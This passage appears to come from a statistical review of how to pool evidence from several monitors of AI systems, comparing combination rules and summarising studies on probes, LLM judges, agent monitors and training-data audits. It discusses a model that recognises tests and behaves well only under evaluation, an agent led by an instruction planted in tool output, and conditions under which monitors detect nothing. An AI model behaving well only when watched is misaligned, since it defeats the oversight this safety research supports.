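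The Cauchy rule was the only one of the seven not guaranteed to be valid under every form of dependence. It nearly agrees with the harmonic mean on small p-values, but Cai and colleagues multiplied the harmonic mean by 5.5 to make it valid and did not adjust the Cauchy value. The Cauchy rule's lead over the harmonic mean is therefore roughly the power lost by guaranteeing validity.

Bonferroni's second place is more surprising, since 20 analyses of one dataset would seem likely to give similar p-values. However, each repetition also draws fresh random weights for the observations, and under the null those weights supply most of the randomness in the test statistic. In large samples the 20 p-values should therefore be nearly independent, and that is when Bonferroni's correction loses the least power. The ranking may not carry over to repeated analyses that differ only in how they split the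 data.

Averaging the e-values lost power because they were converted from p-values. If all 20 splits returned the same p-value, it would have to be about 0.001 for the average e-value to reach 20, the threshold at the 5% level. With the rule that doubles the arithmetic mean of the p-values, 0.025 would be enough.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, studies a case where the researcher can simulate the dependence. The test asks whether one observation with many coordinates, such as a day's returns on nine currencies, fits a specified distribution. It takes the coordinates one at a time and scores each by how far it lies from the value predicted by the earlier ones. The order is arbitrary but changes the scores. With two coordinates whose correlation is 0.9, the observation (2, 0) gives scores of 2.0 and −4.1 in one order and 0 and 4.6 in the other. Pournaderi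 therefore runs the test in 12 random orders and pools the strongly dependent results.

With thresholds guaranteed to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, the pooled tests had rates well below that limit. In an experiment with 20 coordinates and an estimated covariance, the rate was 1.4% to 2.0% for Bonferroni, about 1% for the rule that doubles the average p-value, and 0.1% for the average e-value. Pournaderi then simulated the null distribution of each pooled statistic and adjusted the thresholds until all three rates were close to 5%.

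After that adjustment, the average e-value was among the best. In a setting with ten coordinates and a known distribution, it detected 73% of departures concentrated in one coordinate, the same as the average p-value, while the smallest p-value detected 71%. When departures of the same overall size were spread over every coordinate, the smallest p-value detected 69%, the average e-value 66% and the average p-value 58%. Here too, the average e-value loses power mainly because of its cutoff rather than the averaging.

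The test with more power at one significance level may have less at another. With two of 20 coordinates shifted, the test based on the average p-value had 51.0% power at the 5% level, compared with 48.7% for the test based on the smallest. At the 0.05% level, the average had 4.5% power and the smallest had 6.6%. Multipliers did not cause this reversal, since both tests used simulated thresholds. The average is tiny only if nearly every order gives a tiny p-value, whereas a single such order is enough to make the smallest tiny.

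With a stronger departure spread over all the coordinates, the smallest p-value had more power at both levels, and its lead grew from 13 percentage points at the looser level (89% against 76%) to 30 at the stricter one (39% against 9%). A developer screening thousands of transcripts works at such strict levels, so a comparison at 5% could lead them to choose the wrong rule.

### Which rule loses least?

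For sparse signals with weak dependence, it is hard to find a more powerful rule than Bonferroni, which loses almost no power to its guarantee. In the example with one responding monitor out of five, Bonferroni has 55% power, compared with about 45% for Hommel's rule and 40% for the scaled harmonic mean. Strong dependence does not reduce Bonferroni's power much, but it makes the correlations worth estimating, because the prediction errors are then much more informative than the separate scores.

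For dense signals with weak dependence, every guarantee greatly reduces power. Stouffer's or Fisher's rule, corrected with correlations from safe cases, is the best choice if those correlations are trustworthy at the significance level in use. Bonferroni loses the least power among the guaranteed rules, with 65% against Stouffer's 98%. The harmonic mean with Wilson's threshold has 73% power, and its weaker guarantee seems acceptable for the extra power if the significance level is strict.

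When signals are dense and strongly dependent, there is less power to lose. Twice the arithmetic mean has the most power of the guaranteed rules when the signals are identical, at 28%, but only 1% when they are independent, so it is a risky choice when the dependence is unknown. Hommel's rule has 27% power when the signals are identical and 52% when they are independent, which makes it the safer choice for dense signals. The grid harmonic version is never worse than Hommel's rule.

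Hommel's rule also needs fewer safe reference cases than Bonferroni when the p-values are conformal. If all five monitors rank the new system above every reference case, Hommel's rule needs 228 reference cases to reject at the 1% level, while Bonferroni needs 499.

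## What happens when signals about AI systems are pooled

Most of the power comparisons so far used simulated monitors with known dependence. Researchers have also tried most of the rules on real signals from AI systems, where the dependence is unknown. Pooling the signals usually helped them tell unusual cases from ordinary ones. It is much less clear how many dangerous systems a developer would catch this way at a low false alarm rate.

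### How dependent are the signals?

The most direct estimates of dependence are the earlier ones for panels of language-model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that ten were equivalent to about 3.5. If all the judges in a panel are equally correlated, the equivalent number of independent judges is K/(1 + (K−1)ρ), which gives correlations of about 0.39 and 0.21. At those correlations, a nominal 1% Stouffer test on five signals would have a false alarm rate of about 7% or 4%, and its p-value in the running example would be too small by a factor of about 400 or 90. These conversions are rough, partly because a developer needs the correlation on safe systems alone to set a threshold.

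*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about assuming that a probe reading a model's activations is more independent of a text monitor than a second judge would be. When a model processes text deterministically, the text determines the activations, so a perfect monitor that saw everything the model saw could detect from the text anything that the probe detects.

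Real text monitors are far from perfect, so a probe can still help. In two of the four settings Gao studied, predicting whether an input is high-stakes and predicting whether a model will refuse a request, activation monitors substantially improved detection at low false alarm rates. A probe's errors therefore don't simply duplicate a text monitor's, but this result doesn't give the correlation that an adjusted Stouffer or Fisher rule would need.

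Repeated alarms from one monitor are also dependent. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of an agent's attempts at a task, and the agent makes ten attempts, the probability of at least one false alarm is 40% if the false alarms are independent. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if they never do. To narrow that range, the developer has to observe whole sets of attempts, because single attempts don't show how often false alarms coincide.

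### A model that suspects a test

Power depends on the joint distribution of the signals when a system is dangerous, and one shared cause could matter more than any other. A model that picks up signs of a test may behave well in every evaluation, so that none of them flags it even if it is dangerous in ordinary use.

In the five-signal example, this would affect the three behavioural evaluations, and also the judge if it reads transcripts from those tests. Only the probe might still respond. If danger normally raises each of five independent scores by two standard deviations, Stouffer's rule detects 98% of dangerous systems at the 1% level and Bonferroni detects 65%. If only the probe responds, those rates fall to 8% for Stouffer and 20% for Bonferroni.

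Test awareness can therefore turn a dense signal into a sparse one and reverse the ranking of the rules. In this example, Stouffer's rule has the higher average power unless test awareness makes the signal sparse in about three quarters of dangerous systems. A developer cannot estimate that fraction from safe systems.

The reversal is sharper if a suspicious system behaves *better* than the safe reference systems. If the four quiet scores fall one standard deviation below the safe average, Stouffer's rule detects fewer than one dangerous system in 1,000, while Bonferroni still detects 19%. The Cauchy rule has a similar weakness, which the harmonic mean and Bonferroni avoid. If the probe also shows nothing unusual, no rule can help, because the signals contain no evidence to combine.

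### Three layers of a medical model

*Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) applied four of the rules to detect questions outside the fields of two specialised language models, because both models often make mistakes on such questions. EYE-LLaMA answers questions about eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA analyses social media posts for signs of mental illness.

The method assumes that switching off neurons changes a model's answer to an unfamiliar question sooner than its answer to a familiar one. Gupta and colleagues switched off the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time, until another language model judged that the answer's meaning had changed or 30 neurons were off. An answer that changed early received a high score. They ranked that score among the scores for familiar questions to get a conformal p-value. They did this for layers 7, 15 and 22 and merged the three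 p-values.

The performance measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar question is scored as more alarming than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The unfamiliar questions came from COVID-QA, which covers coronavirus research, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

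| Model and unfamiliar questions | Layer 7 alone | Bonferroni | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The arithmetic mean did best or joint best everywhere, and Bonferroni never beat layer 7 alone. This ranking does not show which rule has the most power at a given false alarm rate. Doubling every merged p-value leaves their order unchanged, so the multiplier that makes a rule valid has no effect on the AUROCs in the table. At the 5% level, a developer who knew that three layers were independent could reject whenever their average p-value was at most 0.22. Guaranteeing that level under any dependence lowers the threshold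 to 0.025, a factor of about nine. For Bonferroni, the same guarantee lowers the threshold by a factor of only 1.02.

For the same reason, a mistake in the harmonic rule had no effect on its AUROC. Gupta and colleagues multiplied the harmonic mean by ln K, which is 1.10 for three tests, but the exact multiplier is 2.75. Their harmonic rule therefore lacks the guarantee they state for it. Their main results use the arithmetic mean, whose multiplier of 2 is correct.

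Coarse scores may explain part of Bonferroni's poor performance. Because the neurons were used in groups of five, up to 30, each layer's score can take only about six values. The smallest of three such p-values therefore has few distinct values and many ties, whereas their average can take up to 216 values. With finer scores, the gap might be smaller.

The coarseness also makes strict decisions difficult. In a separate check on layer 15 of EYE-LLaMA, removing at most ten neurons changed the answers to 59% of familiar questions. The most alarming scores are therefore probably common even when nothing is wrong, so such a layer would rarely, if ever, produce a p-value near 0.05. The average could still rank questions well, even if it could not reject at the 5% level.

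Removing 30 neurons from layer 7 changed about 91% of EYE-LLaMA's answers to familiar questions, compared with 74% for layer 15 and 56% for layer 22. When an answer stayed the same, Gupta and colleagues left that layer out of the average. This makes the weights depend on the data, and the guarantee for a weighted average doesn't cover such weights. If their hypothesis is right, leaving the layer out also discards evidence that the question is familiar. Using a p-value of 1 for an unchanged answer would be safer, but if even one of the three p-values were 1, the doubled average would be too large to reject at any ordinary level.

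Gupta and colleagues checked false alarms at thresholds from 0 to 0.5. The rate for EYE-LLaMA stayed below the threshold throughout, but the rate for MentaLLaMA exceeded it near the top of the range. They attribute this to a calibration sample that did not represent the training data well enough. That may be right, but the error is surprisingly large, because with valid p-values and a threshold of 0.5, the doubled average should raise false alarms only 7% of the time for independent layers and 25% for identical ones. The paper's formula includes the multiplier of 2 but its printed algorithm omits it, so a missing multiplier may have contributed.

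For layer 7 of EYE-LLaMA on COVID-QA, the raw score has an AUROC of 0.53 and the p-value has an AUROC of 0.77. The two should be nearly equal, because a layer's p-value always falls as its score rises and so should rank questions almost identically. Something other than ranking must explain the difference, perhaps the treatment of unchanged answers. Until that is known, the comparison between rules is better evidence than the comparison with raw scores.

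### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no developer would use. Gao compared it with detection at thresholds fixed in advance. Monitors that combined activations with visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957 for high-stakes inputs and 0.935 for refusals. At a false alarm budget of 5%, they detected 64% of the high-stakes inputs and 72% of the refusals.

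The gap was much wider for an agent under attack. An attacker had planted an instruction in a tool's output, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow it. One activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. When Gao grouped ten attempts into a case and set the threshold to allow at most 5% false alarms, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 19% for the main activation monitor and 20% for the one that also used text.

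A detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still detect no dangerous cases at a strict threshold. If 5% of safe cases look more alarming than every dangerous one, the AUROC can still be as high as 0.95. Grouping attempts makes this more likely, because one alarming attempt out of ten is enough to put a safe case in that 5%. Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 dangerous cases. There were only 38, so Gao treats the result as insufficiently supported, although detecting none of the 38 would be unlikely if power were high.

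In the fourth setting, which used a web agent, a monitor reached an AUROC of 0.87 but had only 23 independent safe cases for setting the threshold. Gao's method requires 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is within the chosen limit. This takes at least 29 safe cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%, so the method set no threshold.

An experiment with the Cauchy rule shows why AUROC is a poor guide for choosing a combination rule. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model had seen particular documents in training. A model tends to predict text from its training data unusually well, but often only in a few passages of a long document. Niu and colleagues split each scientific paper into eight chunks and turned each chunk's score into a p-value by ranking it against text the model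 had not seen. They then converted the p-values to Cauchy scores and averaged them.

| Way of pooling the chunks | AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the chunk scores | 0.760 | 7.4% | 19.8% |
| Rank test on the chunk scores | 0.755 | 6.4% | 17.2% |
| Cauchy combination | 0.755 | 15.6% | 23.0% |

The Cauchy rule is no better than the alternatives by AUROC, but at a 1% false alarm rate it detects more than twice as many papers as either alternative. Theory predicts this when only a few chunks carry a signal. The advantage shrinks at a 5% rate, where moderate evidence is enough.

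Niu and colleagues obtained the final p-value by ranking each document's combined score among the combined scores of documents known to be absent from the training data. They did this instead of relying on the Cauchy distribution because chunks of one document share a topic and context, and the ranking allows any dependence between chunks. They also kept every chunk's p-value at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so that a single p-value of 1 could not cancel all the others.

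The method does require exchangeability between the reference documents and unseen target documents. If the true joint distribution of the scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability the two distributions assign to any event), the false alarm rate rises by at most δ. Exchangeability is plausible for the scientific papers, because the seen and unseen papers came from official splits of one collection. It is less plausible for a second dataset, of books, because the seen books date from 2021 or earlier and the unseen ones from 2023.

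They also tested the assumption on medical question-and-answer records by changing the mix of reference cases. When long answers dominated the reference set and only 10% of the audited records had been in training, the share of false accusations exceeded the intended 10%. The shift in reference cases was enough to cause this failure without any dependence between pooled chunks, since each record was a single unit.

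The same study illustrates that rejecting a global null is much easier than locating the signal. When half of the scientific papers in a collection had been in the training data, a test of the whole collection detected this about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. A procedure for identifying the individual papers, with false positives limited to 10% of those it flagged, found fewer than 10% of the papers that had been in the training data.

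### Fourteen image detectors

Fisher's and Stouffer's rules have been tested most broadly on image classifiers. Dadalto and colleagues pooled 14 detectors of unfamiliar images and compared the results on eight datasets. Fisher's rule had the highest average AUROC, 89.8%, followed by Stouffer's with 89.6%. The plain average of the p-values reached 89.3%, Simes's rule 89.2%, the smallest p-value 88.5% and the largest 86.5%.

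Multiplying every combined p-value by the same constant doesn't change AUROC, so some of these figures also apply to rules with guarantees. Bonferroni gives the same ranking of images as the smallest p-value, Hommel's rule the same as Simes's, and twice the average the same as the average. The rules with guarantees therefore rank images almost as well as Fisher's. Any disadvantage they have must come mostly from their stricter thresholds, which this comparison leaves out.

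Pooling added only 1.4 percentage points to the best single detector's average. The 14 detectors' averages ranged from 69.6% to 88.4%, however, and nobody could have known in advance which detector would be best. Even the best one, which ranked first on images of textures, fell well below the pooled rules on the hardest dataset. Fisher's rule was among the top four methods on every dataset. For a developer who doesn't know what kind of danger to expect, this consistency matters more than the small gain in the average.

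The choice of rule mattered more when the task was to judge three images together. When cartoons, paintings and other renderings replaced photographs, Fisher's rule had an AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 82.0% for the smallest p-value and 92.2% for the best single detectors. A change of style may well affect most of the detectors a little, which would make it a dense signal and favour Fisher's rule.

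Dadalto and colleagues corrected Fisher's rule with Brown's method because the detectors were correlated. The correction only rescales the sum, so it cannot change the AUROC. The reported AUROC gains would be the same even if the correction were badly wrong, so they are not evidence that its false alarm rate is right.

A search for the best subset of detectors, made with knowledge of the answers, found four that averaged 91.4%, better than all 14 together, but the best four for an easy dataset differed from the best four for a hard one. Removing the worst detector from the pool did not always help. A weak detector can still contribute if it errs on different cases from the others.

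### Has the model behind an API changed?

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tested whole models instead of single inputs. Companies that sell access to a language model sometimes replace or update it without notice. To detect this, Dima and colleagues generated thousands of short texts and compared the distributions of simple features, such as word count and emotional tone, between two samples. They pooled the p-values from these comparisons in two ways.

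They applied Fisher's rule to word count, sentiment and lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is), and Bonferroni to all their features. To see how small a change the tests could detect, they mixed texts from two OpenAI models in slightly different proportions.

| Test | Difference of 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count alone, 11,000 texts | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Fisher, 11,000 texts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
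| Bonferroni, 11,000 texts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word count alone, 22,000 texts | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Fisher, 22,000 texts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bonferroni, 22,000 texts | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Fisher's rule requires independence, and Dima and colleagues call their three features "arguably independent". That is doubtful, because they also note that measures of lexical diversity are sensitive to text length. Bonferroni is valid without independence, and in this experiment it matched Fisher's rule in power. But every pair of samples compared really did differ, so the table does not show how often either pooled test would raise a false alarm.

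Neither pooled test was as sensitive as word count alone, because the evidence was concentrated in that feature and the other features diluted it or made the threshold stricter. But a developer would have had to choose word count before seeing these results, and the next model change might not change answer length.

### Evidence that accumulates while an agent works

E-processes suit an agent that works in steps, because a developer can check the evidence after each step and stop the agent at any time. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to predict which of an agent's runs will end in a wrong answer. A separate model, the verifier, scores each step. The null hypothesis is that the final answer will be correct, so a false alarm means flagging a successful run.

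Scores from successive steps are strongly dependent, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate one likelihood ratio for the whole sequence so far instead of multiplying a separate one for each step. At each step, a classifier trained on past runs estimates the probability g of success from all the scores up to that point. If a fraction π of all runs succeed, the evidence against success is

(1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

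Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The evidence of failure is then the classifier's odds of failure (0.8/0.2 = 4) times the base odds of success (0.6/0.4 = 1.5), which is 6. It reaches 20, the usual threshold at the 5% level, when the estimated chance of success falls to about 7%.

If the estimated probabilities were exact, this ratio would be an e-process, and the threshold of 1/α would be valid without calibration. Because the estimates contain errors, the method instead sets its threshold from a separate group of successful runs. It records the highest ratio in each run and picks a threshold that future successful runs should exceed with probability at most α. The runs must be independent of each other and come from the same distribution as future runs, but no assumption is needed about dependence within a run. With the error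 allowances that Sadhuka and colleagues use, calibration needs at least 116 successful runs for a 5% level and 765 for a 1% level.

They compared methods on six datasets of mathematics and general questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they allowed a false alarm rate of 40%. Their e-process flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. When they calibrated the verifier's raw scores in the same way, the monitor flagged 36% of failing runs and 12% of successful ones. Part of the e-process's large advantage in power comes from using more of the permitted false alarms. Both false alarm rates are much higher than most developers could accept in a monitor that interrupts users.

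A later comparison, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to E-valuator. Two versions of E-valuator and a simple monitor were applied to the same verifier scores. The simple monitor raises an alarm when any step's score falls below a fixed threshold, which was calibrated on labelled runs. On mathematics problems, the version of this monitor with the stricter guarantee had about the same power as the calibrated version of E-valuator.

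The other version of E-valuator used the threshold 1/α directly. It had the most power at strict levels, but on problems attempted by the language model Mistral-7B it exceeded its permitted false alarm rate at both the 5% and 10% levels. Mistral solved only 26% of the problems, so the classifier had few successful runs to learn from. The guarantee of an e-process applies to the exact ratio, and the estimate used here was not accurate enough for it to hold.

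The two papers also report conflicting results on speed. Schirmer and colleagues found that the simple monitor flagged failing runs after about half of their steps, much earlier than E-valuator. On the same collection of mathematics problems, Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. The papers used different agents and verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues also measured delay only for failures that a monitor caught, which can make a monitor look fast if it catches only the obvious ones.

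In tests on harmful text, the quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of rule. On one dataset, with a verifier trained on similar examples, power was close to 100%. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, every monitor had power below 80% with a general-purpose safety classifier. In the mathematics experiment, at a permitted false alarm rate of 30%, replacing the verifier with the model's confidence in its own words reduced power from over 90% to about 50%.

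A human auditor can use e-processes too. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study auditors who choose each new test case based on earlier results. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum success rate in every sizeable group of cases. Suppose the minimum is 90% and the auditor bets on a rate of 70%. Each failure then multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Three failures in a row give 27, enough to reject at the 5% level.

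Zhou and colleagues report that such audits can sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 cases. The auditor may choose cases freely, but the scores must be correct, and independent once the cases are fixed. If one judge model scores every answer and wrongly marks down a certain style, an auditor who looks for cases like past failures will keep finding more of the judge's errors, and the e-process will multiply them as if each were new evidence.

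### The missing comparisons

None of these papers compares the power of the combination rules at a fixed low false alarm rate on several signals of dangerous behaviour. The widest comparisons use AUROC and concern unfamiliar questions or images. The clearest result at a 1% false alarm rate concerns training data. Schirmer and colleagues monitored harmful text while controlling the false alarm rate, but used one signal at a time and left combining signals to future work.

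Averaging e-values across monitors is also untested here. Sadhuka and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues accumulate evidence over time from one stream of scores, which requires a correct model of that stream. Neither group tests the average's main advantage, which is that it remains valid when several monitors depend on one another in unknown ways. These papers also do not compare the harmonic mean at Wilson's threshold with Bonferroni or Hommel on danger signals, although a developer with five p-values would have to choose among these methods.

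Most of the experiments also test individual questions, documents or runs, which researchers can collect by the thousand, whereas the five danger signals describe a whole AI system. Dima and colleagues tested whole models, but for change rather than danger. To measure power at the level of systems, researchers would need every monitor's score for many systems known to be dangerous. They could use the same scores to measure how the monitors depend on one another when danger is present, which none of these experiments did.

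## Which mistake the guarantee limits, and where to set the threshold

A conservative rule rarely rejects a true null hypothesis, so the choice of null determines which mistake the rule limits. In the five-signal example, the null is that the system is safe, so a conservative rule raises few false alarms but misses more real danger. When the five signals are independent, replacing Stouffer's rule with Bonferroni's lowers detection from 98% to 65%. If the null is instead that the system is dangerous, a conservative rule rarely declares a dangerous system safe, but it delays safe systems.

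### Reversing the null

Suppose a monitor's score is standard normal on safe systems and 2 standard deviations higher on dangerous ones. A 5% test of the null "safe" raises an alarm at scores above 1.64, so it flags 5% of safe systems and misses 36% of dangerous ones. A 5% test of the null "dangerous" clears any system that scores below 0.36, so it wrongly clears 5% of dangerous systems and fails to clear 36% of safe ones.

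A system that scores exactly 1 gets a p-value of 0.16 in both tests, so neither test rejects its null hypothesis. The developer therefore releases the system if the null hypothesis was "safe" and holds it back if it was "dangerous".

Drug regulators have long used the reversed null. A company that sells a generic must show that the drug differs negligibly from the original, so the null is that the difference is at least some margin Δ. The margin is necessary because no finite amount of data can rule out a tiny difference. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that the guarantee covers only claims relative to the margin, which analysts can rarely justify objectively. They would instead report an upper bound on the effect. For the monitor above, a score of 0.2 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.2 + 1.64 = 1.84 standard deviations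 on the shift. Anyone whose losses grow with the shift can convert this to a bound on the loss.

Some statisticians consider such bounds merely exploratory, because the data used to compute a bound always reject the hypothesis that the shift exceeds it. Koobs and Koning reply that it is better to judge a procedure by how useful it is to decision makers.

AI systems pose a harder problem, because bounding the shift in a score bounds the danger only if danger changes the score. A dangerous model that behaves well because its inputs look like a test may produce no shift, whatever the margin. Conformal p-values for the null hypothesis that a system is dangerous also require a reference set of dangerous systems. The set must contain at least 19 systems for a p-value to reach 0.05, and the new system, if dangerous, must be exchangeable with them.

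### Several tests of one danger

Suppose all five monitors look for the same danger, and any system that has it scores at least 2 standard deviations higher on each. Each monitor then gives a valid p-value for the null hypothesis that the system is dangerous, and the combination rules apply as before. At the 1% level with independent monitors, the earlier figure of 65% for Bonferroni is now the share of safe systems it clears.

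Validity now depends on how the monitors are related on *dangerous* systems, which the developer cannot learn from safe cases. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 on those systems, a nominal 1% Stouffer test wrongly clears 9% of them. A guarantee that holds under every dependence is more useful in this direction, because the developer has very few dangerous cases from which to estimate correlations.

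The assumption that every monitor responds is strong. If a danger changes only the probe's score, each of the other four monitors still has a 19% chance of a score low enough for Bonferroni to clear the system. If the monitors are independent, the nominal 1% test clears 57% of such systems. This happens because four of the five p-values are invalid for that danger, not because of a flaw in Bonferroni's correction.

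### Safety on every dimension

A developer often wants to claim more broadly that a system is safe on all K dimensions, such as deception, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The null is then that the system is dangerous on *at least one* of them. If each dimension has a valid p-value for the null "dangerous on this dimension", the developer can reject the overall null at level α when all K p-values are at or below α, so the largest p-value is a valid combined p-value with no correction.

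To see why, suppose the system is dangerous on dimension j. Whatever the other tests do,

P(all K p-values ≤ α) ≤ P(pⱼ ≤ α) ≤ α.

This holds under any dependence. Statisticians call it the *intersection–union test*, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Roger Berger (1982). If the p-values on five dimensions are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, the combined p-value is the largest of them, 0.05.

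Even specialists confuse this test with its opposite, the union–intersection test, which rejects when any one test does. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrects readers who had attributed the wrong test to him and notes that only the union–intersection test requires a stricter significance level for each individual test. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, lists "co-primary" endpoints, meaning a drug must succeed on all of them, among the cases where the error rate is not inflated or needs no statistical adjustment.

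Loosening the individual levels is unsafe even when the five tests are independent, because a system may be dangerous on only one dimension. With each test at the 55% level, a system that is dangerous on one dimension and obviously safe on the other four would pass 55% of the time. The rate falls to 0.55⁵, or about 5%, only if the system is dangerous on all five.

The test needs no correction, but it can have very little power. If a safe system passes each 5% test 64% of the time and the tests are independent, it passes all five only 11% of the time. Collecting four times as much independent data on each dimension would fix this by doubling the gap between safe and dangerous scores to 4 standard deviations. A safe system would then pass all five tests 95% of the time.

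Some claims fall between "any" and "all". *Interpolation and coherence in multiple testing* (2026) describes a test of the null that at least two of three hypotheses are true. The test applies Bonferroni's correction to each pair of p-values and takes the largest result. Suppose the null hypotheses are that a system is dangerous on each of three dimensions, and their p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40. The pairs give 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, so the developer can conclude at the 5% level that the system is dangerous on at most one dimension. The intersection–union test gives 0.40, so the developer can't conclude at that level that the system is dangerous on none.

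If each dimension has several tests, the developer can merge their p-values within each dimension using a rule such as Hommel's, then take the largest merged p-value across dimensions.

### A high p-value is not evidence of safety

A high combined p-value from a test of the null "safe" is not enough to clear a system, though clearing it this way would be easier. Suppose five independent monitors each return a p-value of 0.2. Bonferroni's correction gives a combined p-value of 1, the highest possible. If danger would raise every score by 2 standard deviations, these five p-values are 4.9 times as likely on a safe system as on a dangerous one. But if it would raise them by only 1, they are 5.5 times as likely on a dangerous system.

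The p-value is the same in both cases because its calculation uses only the null. It can be high because the system is safe or because the monitors are weak, and a conservative rule's multiplier raises it further. Without further assumptions, a low e-value is not evidence of safety either, as *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* warns. To support a claim of safety, the developer needs a test of the reversed null, or a likelihood ratio against a stated kind of danger.

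### What each threshold costs

Significance levels such as 5% take no account of how bad each mistake would be. Bayesian decision theory does, by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, write out the rule for a test: compare the cost of each possible mistake, weighted by its probability given the data. Let π be the probability of danger before the data arrive. The developer should then raise the alarm when

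likelihood ratio > (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

If 1% of systems are dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio threshold for flagging a system is 99 × 1/100 = 0.99. An e-value test at the 5% level rejects only when the e-value reaches 20.

This developer sounds the alarm even at a likelihood ratio of 1, which favours neither hypothesis. Without any data, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for staying silent and 0.99 for sounding the alarm, so the developer needs evidence of safety to justify silence.

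The next table applies several thresholds to the single monitor from the start of this section. It covers 10,000 systems, 100 of them dangerous, and gives the total loss in units of one false alarm.

| Rule | Alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds | False alarms | Dangerous systems missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | 0.99 | 1,580 | 16 | 3,200 |
| 5% test of "dangerous" | 0.28 | 3,580 | 5 | 4,100 |
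| 5% test of "safe" | 3.6 | 495 | 36 | 4,100 |
| E-value test of "safe" at 5% | 20 | 62 | 69 | 7,000 |

A threshold of 20 has more than twice the expected loss of the best threshold. It would be the best choice if a miss were only about five times as bad as a false alarm, or if only one system in 2,000 were dangerous.

A threshold near 1 can also make the dependence between monitors matter much less. Suppose danger raises all five scores by 2 standard deviations, and each pair has the same correlation ρ on safe and dangerous systems. The logarithm of the joint likelihood ratio is then

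(2Σz − 10) / (1 + 4ρ).

The correlation changes the size of this number but not its sign, so the ratio exceeds 1 whenever the average z-score exceeds 1. A threshold of 0.99 barely changes that cutoff. At a threshold of 20, the average z-score must exceed 1.3 if the monitors are independent and 1.9 if the correlation is 0.5. Unknown dependence is therefore mainly a problem for a developer who demands strong evidence before acting. That conclusion no longer holds if only some of the monitors respond, and the false alarm rate depends on the correlation either way.

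### Should costs or error rates set the threshold?

When someone has to act on the result, it seems natural to base the threshold on the losses from each kind of error. *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (Lindley, 1998) argued that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision and not purely an inference, and found that a full analysis of expected loss gave a seriously different answer from the usual significance tests. A fixed threshold also implies a judgment about priors and losses, even if no one has defended it. A developer who waits for a likelihood ratio of 20 acts as if the prior odds of safety, multiplied by the relative loss from a false alarm, were 20.

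But the inputs are hard to agree on. The threshold is 0.99 if the prior probability of danger is 1%, about 10 if it is 0.1%, and 0.09 if it is 10%. Nobody has a record of past systems that would settle the prior for a new generation of AI models. The likelihood ratio also requires a model of how dangerous systems score, including how the monitors depend on one another when danger is present. A false alarm rate requires neither a prior nor such a model, and outsiders can check it on safe cases. Chugg and colleagues note that the Bayesian approach gives up any false alarm guarantee that holds without a prior.

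Another reason to use fixed limits is that a review team can investigate only so many alarms. The cost-based threshold in the table produces about 1,580 false alarms. If the team can investigate only 200, the rest go unread, and the assumption that every false alarm costs the same no longer holds.

The two approaches can be combined. Chugg and colleagues show that a Bayesian can meet a limit on expected losses under the null by raising the assumed loss from a false alarm until the limit holds. To stay within 200 false alarms, the developer in the example must raise the threshold from 0.99 to about 8.2, as if the loss from each false alarm were about eight times the stated amount. This increases the number of missed systems from 16 to 52. The calculation is more useful than either threshold alone because it shows what a larger review team would be worth.

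A fixed false alarm rate is a sensible constraint for routine transcript monitoring, where false alarms are frequent and staff are limited. It is harder to defend as the only criterion for releasing a powerful system, because such decisions are rare and a miss could be far worse than a delay.

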